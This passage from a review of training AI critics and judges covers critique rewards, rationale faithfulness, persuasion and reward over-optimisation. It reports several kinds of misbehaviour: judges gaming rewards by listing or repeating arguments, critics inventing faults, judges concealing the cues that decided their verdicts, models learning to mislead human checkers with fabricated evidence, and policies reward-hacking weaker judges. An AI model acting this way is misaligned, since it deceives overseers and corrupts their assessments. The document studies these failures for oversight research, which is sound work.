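A critic can still invent bugs even when one real bug is known. Suppose each claim in a critique has an independent 20% chance of naming the inserted bug. A critique with five claims then has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of catching it, even though most of those claims are wrong or trivial. McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

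They had contractors rate invented bugs and nitpicks separately, and told them to favour accurate and concise critiques overall. Reinforcement learning on these ratings made the critic more cautious. It invented fewer bugs, but on natural bugs it could also be less thorough than ChatGPT. The researchers then added a search that generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest

score = reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

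Suppose a critique of two passages has a reward-model score of 1.4 and a critique of four passages has a score of 1.0. The shorter critique scores higher with k = 0.1, by 1.6 to 1.4, but the longer one scores higher with k = 0.3, by 2.2 to 2.0. Developers can therefore choose the balance between missed and invented bugs without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance is best for training other models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though the absolute rate of invented bugs remained high.

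CriticGPT also found faults outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second readers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The difference probably overstates how many faults CriticGPT found, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have swayed some readers.

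### Similarity to a human critique

Training can also reward a critic for making the same points as a person. The atomic matching in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* does this, as does RM-NLHF, which Wang and colleagues at Alibaba developed for judges that compare two answers and write critiques before giving a verdict. They first measured how often such judges show spurious correctness, meaning a correct verdict with a flawed critique. On HelpSteer3, this was true of 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In mathematics, the same models almost never reached a correct answer through a flawed solution.

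They then compared ways to detect flawed critiques, using 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels only 49% of the time when it judged a critique directly, but 86% of the time when it extracted the core arguments from the critique and from a human one and measured how well they matched. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. The sample is tiny, but the large differences suggest that a model needs something to compare a critique with.

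In training, a judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus if its critique matches the human one with an F1 above 0.5. An earlier version of the reward used recall, the share of human arguments that the judge also makes, and the judge learned to list a large number of arguments. If a person makes two core arguments and the judge lists ten, including both, its recall is 1 but its precision is only 0.2. Its F1 is therefore 0.33, and it gets no bonus.

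F1 didn't stop the gaming completely. Late in long training runs, the judge began to repeat the same criticisms. Its critiques became very long and its score for them rose, while its reward for verdicts fell. The grading model had presumably counted each repeat as another match. Wang and colleagues changed the grading model's prompt so that it checks for repeated arguments first.

Most preference data have no human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would get. MetaRM learns from the cases with human critiques and scores the judge's critiques in the rest. When trained only once at the start, it became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed, so they updated it at every step. Without MetaRM, adding the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than using verdict-only reward throughout.

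The critique reward seems to change what judges write. A judge trained on verdicts alone relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" in its critiques, while RM-NLHF more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated". The reward also improved verdict accuracy by 1.9 points, rather than the 3.2 implied by the study's reported averages. The study reports that the seven-billion-parameter judge averaged 64.8% on seven test sets with the reward and 61.6% without it, but the seven published scores for the full method average 63.4%.

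Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, found even less. They trained judges on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques, and measured average accuracy on seven test sets.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdict-only reward | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

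RM-NLHF was slightly better than verdict-only reward on one model and slightly worse on the other. A rival team ran the method with a third as many human critiques, so the results may understate how well it works. But they suggest that rewarding similarity to a human critique with a single number adds little to the accuracy of verdicts.

EnGRICH keeps more of what the critique contains. One model, trained on human critiques, lists the key points that a good critique of the case should make. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m, u and e as the numbers of points in those three groups, the critique's score is

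2m / (2m + u + 2e).

If a judge gets three of five points right and omits two, it scores 6/8 = 0.75. If it omits one and misstates the other, it scores 6/9 = 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. The marks are also used when every sampled judgment reaches the wrong verdict. The judge then sees the marks for one of those judgments, but not the right verdict, and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, the judge can learn from a case that it would otherwise learn nothing from.

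The formula has no term for claims that aren't on the list, so a judge can invent a fault without penalty unless that fault misstates one of the key points. The judge doesn't seem to have exploited this by adding many extra claims, since its critiques were about as long as those from the other methods.

The ablations on Gemma help explain the gain. Without the critique score, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 68.2%, and spurious correctness rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. When Li and colleagues instead trained the model that lists key points only on human critiques, with no later updates, accuracy fell to 66.7%, lower than with verdict-only reward. The later updates partly use ordinary preference labels, because they favour lists under which critiques with correct verdicts score higher. So the human critiques don't account for all of the accuracy gain. A strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, also turned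 the human critiques into the first lists of key points, and may have added some of its own knowledge.

### Whether the revision works

A critique that points out a real fault should help someone fix the work, so Wang and colleagues tested their trained judges by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite programs using the judges' critiques. The programs came from HumanEval+, a coding test, and Gemini was told to change only what the critiques called for. The rewritten programs passed 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with those of the judge trained on verdicts alone.

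The success of a revision can also serve as the training reward. *RL4F* (2023), an early example, used reinforcement learning to train a critic to help GPT-3 repair its answers. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to competitive programming. Its critic, CTRL, reads a problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on whether the program is correct. A fixed model then revises the program, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if the new version passes every test and 0 otherwise.

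Few critiques from an untrained critic lead to a successful revision, so the researchers began with imitation. They had the model write critiques while it could see the test results, then trained it to produce the same critiques without seeing them. They then used reinforcement learning. The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, as shares of all problems.

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Final pass rate |
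|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.88% |
| Untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After imitation | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| The same, three rounds of revision | 8.12% | 0.85% | 15.15% |

After imitation, the critic's complaints about good answers led the revising model to break nearly two in five of the programs that had been correct. A reward based on the revision penalises such complaints, and after reinforcement learning the figure was about one in nine. The final critic did as well without seeing any test results (11.76%) as the untrained model did when it could see them.

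The same reward hardly improved the critic's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Its F1 rose from 61.2% to 68.6% with imitation, then only to 69.1% with reinforcement learning. This is understandable, because a critic can get a program fixed without knowing what is wrong with it. It can tell the revising model to start again, which sometimes succeeds by luck, or it can work out a solution itself and describe it. Xie and colleagues found that programs changed more after CTRL's critiques than after the untrained model's, with an average similarity to the original of 0.31 instead of 0.48. They concluded that CTRL is willing to recommend major repairs when a program needs them, but the果 result is equally consistent with a critic that recommends a rewrite whenever it is unsure. On another test set, LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs timed out, up from 10.5% of the originals.

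*Critique-RL* (2025) also found that rewards based only on the revised answer make critiques more helpful but neglect the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it split training into two stages. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards the verdict and the revision together. Its critic could find the step where a mathematical solution goes wrong, even without training on labels for individual steps. This is some evidence that rewarding both teaches a critic to locate faults and not just to prompt a second attempt.

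Adding a reward for the verdict brings back the problem of spurious correctness. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) addresses this by sampling several revisions for each critique and counting how many are correct. If a critique leads to seven correct revisions out of eight, it probably contains something useful, whereas one correct revision out of eight could easily be luck. Adding this count to the reward for the verdict can improve both the model's critiques and its own solutions. But repeated sampling corrects only for luck, so a critic that writes out the full solution would still score well.

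Without tests, someone has to judge whether a revision is better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critiques according to preferences between the revised answers and does not grade the critiques themselves. If those preferences favour long answers, a critic can earn reward by asking for more detail.

Training can reward a critic for its effect on a judge instead of its effect on a revision. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic received reward when it convinced a language-model judge of the correct verdict on a solution. The critic improved only slowly. The paper suggests that the judge was either too noisy or too resistant to changing its verdict. Under this reward, an invented fault in a wrong solution gets as much reward as a real one if the judge accepts it.

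### Confirmation from outside

The most direct approach is to reward a critic only if the fault it names is real. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a language model, the meta-verifier, to decide this. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an external validator, which checks facts against Wikipedia or runs the code.

For each biography that another model writes, the critic names one sentence and one false claim in it. For each program, it proposes one input meant to make the program fail. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic wins. Otherwise the writer wins. Both models train on the results, so the critic has to keep finding new faults as the writer stops making the old ones.

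A critic could cheat by attributing a false claim to a biography that never made it. If a biography of Einstein says he was born in Ulm, the critic might report that it says New York, and a check against Wikipedia would find that claim false. Wu and colleagues therefore first check that the sentence the critic names makes the claim. For code, they run the critic's proposed input on a reference program that passes the original tests. The input counts only if the reference program can handle it and its output differs from that of the program being critiqued. A critic could still propose an input that the problem never asked the program to handle, as long as the reference program happens to accept it.

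Two ablations with Qwen3-4B show how much the results depend on the validator and on continued training. The last column is the share of the biography's facts that are correct.

| Set-up | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random answers from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Critic not trained | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
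| Critic trained with the writer | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

Training did not help when the validator's answers were random. With a trained critic, the writer stated more correct facts than before. The share of facts that were correct was slightly higher with an untrained critic, but partly because the writer stated fewer facts. In the coding experiments, the share of the untrained critic's inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% after a few rounds, as the writer adapted to the critic's habits. The trained critic's rate stayed above 39%.

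RLAC's critic learns only part of what a reviewer does. Its instructions always require it to name an error, so it can't report that a biography is sound. Any confirmed fault earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor finding a serious error over a trivial one that is easier to prove. The critic also gets no reward for a fault that the validator can't check. In the bridge example, a validator with the engineers' report could confirm that summary B has the wrong date, but a critic that pointed out summary A's missing repair time would get no credit, because the omission doesn't make any sentence false.

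## Whether trained rationales are faithful or only persuasive

A validator can confirm that the date in bridge summary B is wrong, but this doesn't show that the date is why an overseer preferred A. An overseer that always picks the shorter summary could cite the same error, and the validator would accept it.

### Soundness, faithfulness and persuasiveness

A rationale is sound if its claims are true and support the verdict. It is faithful if it states what produced the verdict. Its persuasiveness is how much it raises the chance that a reader accepts the verdict, right or wrong. Soundness depends on the work under review, faithfulness on what happened inside the overseer, and persuasiveness on the reader.

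Each property can therefore occur without the other two. In these cases, the reader has the two bridge summaries but not the engineers' report or the city's closure log.

| How the overseer decides | Its rationale | Sound | Faithful | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the shorter summary, A | "Entry 14 of the closure log confirms A's date." | Yes | No | No |
| Picks the first summary, A | "A comes first." | No | Yes | No |
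| Picks the fuller summary, B | "B has the right closure date." | No | No | Yes |

The first rationale is true and relevant, but the overseer based its decision on length, and the reader can't look up the entry. The second accurately states the overseer's reason, which is a bad one. The third is false, because the overseer based its decision on completeness and didn't check the date, but a reader without the report has no reason to doubt the rationale.

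Soundness, faithfulness and persuasiveness each need a different test. Researchers test soundness by comparing an overseer's reasons with human ones or by checking its claims against the work. To test faithfulness, they attach an irrelevant cue to the texts and vary it. If the verdict changes, the cue decided the case, and a faithful rationale has to mention it; otherwise the rationale can leave it out. Sun and colleagues varied the evidence instead in their work with DeCert. This kind of test shows whether the rationale changes with the texts, but they don't claim that it reveals how the model decides. To measure persuasiveness, researchers compare how often readers accept wrong verdicts with and without the rationale.

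### Rationales that agree with the verdict

An overseer's rationale usually supports its verdict, but this agreement may not reflect careful reasoning. In *PRIMEAPE*, twelve judge models compared pairs of answers in seven languages and wrote a rationale before each verdict. Annotators then read 390 of the rationales, without seeing the questions or answers, and named the verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they named that same wrong verdict for 87% of the rationales and the correct one for 2%.

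The 2% is low largely because a rationale that supports A can't also support B. But the content of the rationales differed too. An automatic comparison with human rationales gave a coverage score of 36 to 39 out of 100 when the judge's verdict was right and 21 to 23 when it was wrong. The judges evidently missed more of what mattered when they were wrong, but a reader would need the human rationale, or the answers themselves, to notice.

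Asking for rationales didn't reliably improve the verdicts. When judges assessed five criteria in one call, rationales raised their average score (macro-F1, which weights each possible verdict equally) by 1.4 points, mostly because three weak judges produced more usable output. Six of the other nine got worse. When each criterion had its own call, the average fell by 1.5 points, although the rationales were twice as long.

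These judges followed prompts and had no special training on rationales. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from one annotator's label, which a second person had reviewed, so some of the rationales may defend a reasonable minority view.

### Cues that move the verdict but not the rationale

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model can choose an answer because of a hidden cue and leave the cue out of its written reasoning. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, looked for the same behaviour in models acting as judges. They gave six models pairs of answers with an invented label after each, such as one dating the answer to 1950 or 2025, and then swapped only the labels.

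The table gives the results for the date labels on 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels swapped places. The other figure is the share of reasons that mentioned the dates.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
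| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku, the sixth judge, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the dates. Across all kinds of label, judges mentioned the label in an average of 10% of their reasons for factual answers and 2% of those for stories.

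Those averages understate the judges' faithfulness, because a judge needn't mention a label that didn't affect its verdict. A shift of 30 points means the dates decided the verdict in at least 30% of the pairs. A perfectly faithful GPT-4o would therefore have mentioned the dates in at least 30% of its reasons, but it mentioned them in none. By the same calculation, the figures for Gemma and Qwen are compatible with faithfulness on factual answers but not on stories.

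Mentioning a cue in a rationale doesn't prove that the cue influenced the answer. Qwen mentioned labels for the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual answers, but swapping the labels moved its choices by only 3 points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, and argues that reasoning can also be faithful without mentioning the hint. Real acknowledgment is hard to detect. In that study, human annotators agreed with only 36% of the cases gpt-oss-20b flagged, compared with 80% of those GPT-4o flagged.

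*The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier test with the same design, found that GPT-4o and Gemini never mentioned the labels and credited qualities such as clarity or completeness. These judges' silence about the cue is less surprising given the output format in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, where the prompt required the verdict before the reason, so the reason couldn't have produced the verdict.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether it helps to have judges write the evidence first. Five small open models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. The judges first saw false labels for who had written each summary, then the true ones. Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction. When the judges had to record quotations and notes, and could use only those notes to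 score the summaries, they changed 5% to 22%.

Part of that improvement comes from ties, because a judge that declares a tie has less reason to revise its verdict. When they saw no labels, judges with the notes called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while judges without notes almost never did. A tie was the right answer here, but the result may not carry over to pairs in which one text is better.

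A second test avoids some of this difficulty. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, between 4% and 11% of verdicts moved towards it in the ordinary format and at most 2% with the locked notes. Merely telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised the figure to between 9% and 14%. Perhaps the criteria gave the judges more ways to justify preferring the longer text. The study covers only summaries and reports no margins of error. It also reports that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, but the values of 0.75 to 0.81 are hard to interpret because two unrelated texts should score about 0.5 on its scale.

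### Judges trained to write rationales

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested five speech judges that write rationales, three of them fine-tuned to assess speech quality. They changed one property of a recording at a time and searched the rationales for words describing the change.

All five judges favoured a recording that was 6 decibels louder than an otherwise identical one, with an average preference of 0.578, where 0.5 means indifference. Human listeners did too (0.612), though loudness isn't evidence of better speech. The judges also preferred a fuller wording of the same sentence more strongly than listeners did (0.707 against 0.547). Padding the shorter version with silence or repeating it didn't make it win, so the judges weren't simply choosing the longer recording.

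UniSRM, one of the fine-tuned judges, never used words for loudness in its rationales. Adding a second of silence to each end of a recording lowered UniSRM's preference for that recording to 0.069, so the silence was decisive nearly every time. Yet words for silence appeared in at most a few percent of the judges' rationales. Repeated speech was a partial exception, which four judges mentioned in 6% to 28% of cases.

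The search counted words, so it would miss rationales that used "prosody" to refer to pauses. This could explain some omissions, but a rationale that mentions only prosody still doesn't help a developer discover that the judge penalizes silence. Huo and colleagues suggest that training data full of broad terms such as "naturalness" may teach a judge to write fluently without identifying what it heard. Their study shows that a judge can learn to write rationales without learning to report what affects its verdicts. It can't show whether training made the rationales less faithful, because they didn't compare the fine-tuned judges with the same models before training.

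### Rewards for faithfulness

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains why better grading of the text can't by itself ensure that rationales are faithful. A reward model's only input is what the other model wrote, so it can't distinguish reasoning that produced an answer from a justification added afterwards. If one overseer checks the dates and another judges by length, and both write "A has the right date", a grader has to give them the same mark. This limit applies to every reward for sound reasons, including those based on human checklists.

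Developers can instead reward the outcome of an intervention, such as whether a model's decision changes when they alter its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried this with models that choose between acting and abstaining. The reward didn't measurably improve faithfulness, or even raise the quantity it targeted. One explanation is that a model can react to the removal or corruption of its reasoning because it expects some reasoning to be there, regardless of the content. Runs with the same accuracy reward also differed from each other more than runs with different rewards did, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that a reward works.

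*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* had more success when it added its own measures of causal importance and verifiability to the reward. The two studies used different tasks and measures. Both trained models to solve problems or choose actions, so neither settles whether the approach would work for an overseer.

### Better evidence and more convincing errors

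In *SPEECHCRITIC*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a speech judge to point to the word or pause that supports its verdict. The judge hears an English recording and two Japanese versions, compares them on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio defects, and picks a winner. It first learned by imitating about 8,000 sets of verdicts and rationales written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reinforcement learning then rewarded its verdicts but not its rationales.

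Listeners compared rationales from before and after the second stage in 28 cases where both versions of the judge had picked the same winner. They preferred the evidence in the later rationale 11 times and in the earlier one once, and found no meaningful difference in the other 16. This result contrasts with the experiments on HelpSteer3, where verdict-only reward often made reasons worse.

The form of the reward may explain the difference. When the overall verdict was right, the study's main reward also gave credit for verdicts on the separate dimensions. A judge under this reward has to detect how two recordings differ in timing or emotion, which a reward for picking the winner alone doesn't require. The tests also measured different things. The HelpSteer3 studies compared reasons with references, while listeners in this study chose between two texts.

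Training on rationales had no visible effect on accuracy in the imitation stage. A judge trained to imitate only verdicts and one trained to imitate verdicts with rationales both picked the right winner in 70.69% of cases, with one training run each.

Another, less reassuring comparison in the study involved two judges distilled from different teachers. One teacher was Qwen3-Omni, a larger model that had no training on the task and saw extra notes about each case. The other was a smaller model that had already learned the task.

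| | Untrained larger teacher | Trained smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall winner | 73.8% | 71.7% |
| Score on separate dimensions (macro-F1) | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| Average length of response | 488 tokens | 322 tokens |
| Listeners preferred its rationale | 15 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Listeners preferred its evidence | 13 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The judge with the longer rationales was worse at judging the separate dimensions, but listeners liked its rationales more. This preference appeared mainly when one of the judges had a dimension wrong or both had picked the wrong winner. Huo and colleagues suggest that length and detail made the errors more convincing.

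The evidence is weak. When the researchers repeated 22 comparisons, the overall preference came out the same only 27% of the time, although with three possible answers about a third would match by chance. Agreement on narrower questions, such as which rationale had better evidence, was 41% to 64%, so the counts for evidence are more believable than those for overall preference. But listeners can say that a rationale seems well supported without having checked all of it, so even the counts for evidence don't separate soundness from persuasiveness.

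GPT-5.4, which read the text but couldn't hear the recordings, scored how precisely each rationale located its evidence. These scores barely predicted which rationale listeners found better grounded (an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance), so they were no substitute for the listeners' judgments.

### What explanations do to readers

The accuracy of people's decisions is, on its own, a poor measure of whether explanations help them. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a reader accepts 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The reader accepts 48 right answers and rejects 14 wrong ones, making 62 correct decisions. Suppose explanations then raise both acceptance rates by 20 points. The reader now accepts 64 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, making 74 correct decisions, although the gap between the two rates is still 30 points and the reader accepts 10 wrong answers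 instead of 6. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanations would have no effect on the reader's accuracy.

The most detailed figures on how explanations persuade come from AI readers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on wrong answers with and without an explanation. A plain explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected those answers by 12.7 points, and one written to persuade lowered it by 12.5, so an explanation can mislead even when its writer isn't trying to. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when empty text in the same format was added. This matters for any system in which one overseer reads another's rationale.

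People can behave the same way. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Participants also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, so they weren't just skipping the text.

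*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people accept more wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this effect. Much of rationale training removes such inconsistencies. Filters discard rationales that don't lead to the recorded verdict, and joint rewards tie the reasons to the verdict. If an overseer is still wrong after this training, readers may lack one of the few signs that could alert them to the error.

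The best result on the other side comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which compared several kinds of support using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Support | Agreed with correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
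| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw its explanations answered 72.5% correctly, so they did better than they would have by accepting every answer. They must have used the explanations to find errors.

A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, while many predictions come without that evidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and likewise found that improving this required suitable outside information. An overseer's reader should therefore have the work under review, its sources, and time to consult them.

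These human studies tested explanations of an AI's own answers and predictions. An explanation of a verdict on another system's work could affect readers differently, particularly if it reports faults. A critic that invents faults, as CriticGPT sometimes did, might make readers too suspicious instead of too trusting.

### Learning to convince a reader who can't check

Explanations may mislead readers by accident, but training can also reward a model for misleading them. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. A reward model based on human preferences or evaluations scored the first model. The second model's reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked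 programs in a pilot study.

After training, people's approval of the outputs rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points for the story questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for the programs, but correctness hardly changed. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The same share rose by 18.3 points for programs. The question-answering model had learned to invent or select evidence and to build consistent but untrue arguments. People had only three minutes to check its answers against the story.

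Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward only how convincing the argument sounded. When the researchers reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

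They then repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, full stories for both the model and its reward model, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original effect depended on more than the missing text.

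Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so their reply doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It does weaken the claim that ordinary training produces this result. In the programming experiment, about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing text, but nobody has rerun it with the full descriptions.

The repaired experiment suggests that a writer has more reason to be correct when the reader can check the argument against the story. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of good arguments for right answers. A reader who can't consult the story might also accept 80% of good arguments for wrong answers, so the writer gains nothing by being right. If the reader can check the story and accepts only 30% of good arguments for wrong answers, the writer succeeds much more often by being right.

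### Arguments under a reader who checks

Some training methods try to use this difference. In a prover-verifier game, one model learns to write solutions that a second model can check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* notes that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) and later researchers used this method to train models to write clear reasoning, and that the reasoning was also clear to human readers.

In debate, two models argue for different answers. Each has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so a weak reader may not have to find every error alone. Khan and colleagues state their result in the title of their 2024 study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Wen and colleagues later took the evaluations for one of their reward models from that study. According to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in the debate study had several sources of information for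 deciding whether an argument was correct, while Wen and colleagues' reward model had none of them.

Persuasion can be a useful training target, but only to the extent that the reader can catch false arguments. Having a reader who checks the arguments also doesn't guarantee that the model learns quickly. The critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, improved slowly.

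An overseer writes a rationale for its own verdict, and usually no one argues for the other verdict. The reader may have asked for an overseer because checking the work directly was too hard. Developers could have a second overseer argue for the other verdict, which would at least bring out considerations the first one omitted.

### Which property training has improved

The case for soundness is the strongest of the three. When developers graded overseers on giving the reasons that people give, or on reporting faults that a meta-verifier confirms, the overseers got better at it. Much of this evidence comes from tests that resemble the training reward, but the reasons given by DeCert's overseer also became more like people's without it being trained on human reasons.

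No comparable result exists for faithfulness. Judges that write rationales, including fine-tuned judges, leave out cues that decide their verdicts, and the direct attempts to reward faithfulness have involved other kinds of model. DeCert's rationales followed changes in the evidence more closely after training, but that does not show what produced the verdicts.

The rationales have probably also become more persuasive, since sound, specific and consistent text is easier to believe. But the only comparison of trained overseers that bears directly on this is a small one between SpeechCritic's two distilled judges, and it measured which rationale listeners preferred, not whether they accepted the verdict. A better experiment would train one overseer on verdicts and another on the same verdicts with rationales, have both explain their decisions, and count how many of each overseer's wrong verdicts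 people accept. Planting a cue in both training sets would also test faithfulness.

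## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of overseer

A policy in training usually receives only the overseer's score, even when the overseer also writes good reasons for it. The format of supervision can still matter, because it may change which outputs score well. Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to which outputs those will be, because the test contains only outputs collected beforehand, while the policy keeps generating new ones and shifts towards whatever the overseer rewards.

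Suppose one output in a thousand contains a trick that always earns the top score. On a test set of similar outputs, falling for the trick lowers the overseer's accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. But if each round of training doubles the odds that the policy uses the trick, about half of its outputs will contain it after ten rounds. An overseer therefore has to be reliable on the outputs the policy will explore during optimisation as well as on those already labelled, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

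In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem by using a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label the training data for smaller reward models. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell. This pattern is known as reward over-optimisation.

An overseer's accuracy can change as the model it oversees is trained. In a toy experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model ranked the first policy's outputs accurately but got worse as the policy changed. Repeatedly retraining it, with more weight on outputs typical of the current policy, led to a nearly optimal policy in three rounds.

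Standard benchmarks can't track such changes. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores are a good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, the result also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse policies. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted policy quality better.

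### One gold standard, several ways to learn from it

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a gold standard to compare formats of supervision. Theirs was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing and then gives an answer a score from 0 to 9. It scored about 164,000 answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the results in four ways:

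- **Scores alone.** The judge learned to output the gold standard's score without any reasoning.
- **Scores with rubrics.** The judge did the same, but also read a rubric that the gold standard had written for each instruction.
- **Reasoning traces.** The judge imitated the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores, then went through reinforcement learning.
- **Verdict-only reinforcement learning.** The judge reasoned in writing before scoring, but never saw the gold standard's reasoning.

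With s for the gold standard's score and ŝ for the judge's, the reward in reinforcement learning was

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81.

A judge that gave 5 where the gold standard gave 7 earned 1 − 4/81 = 0.95, and one that gave no valid score earned −1. Judges that had already imitated the traces had learned most of what they knew about judging from them, and this stage mostly fixed the format of their outputs. Malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to under 1%.

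The researchers then trained three small language models as policies for up to 1,200 steps and scored them with the gold standard on 1,000 new instructions. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard and the outcome for its policies. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Learned from | Agreement | Policies, by the gold standard's scores |
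|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Scores alone | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B | Scores with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B | Verdict-only reinforcement learning | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B | Verdict-only reinforcement learning | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B | Reasoning traces | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B | Reasoning traces | 89.34 | High scores |

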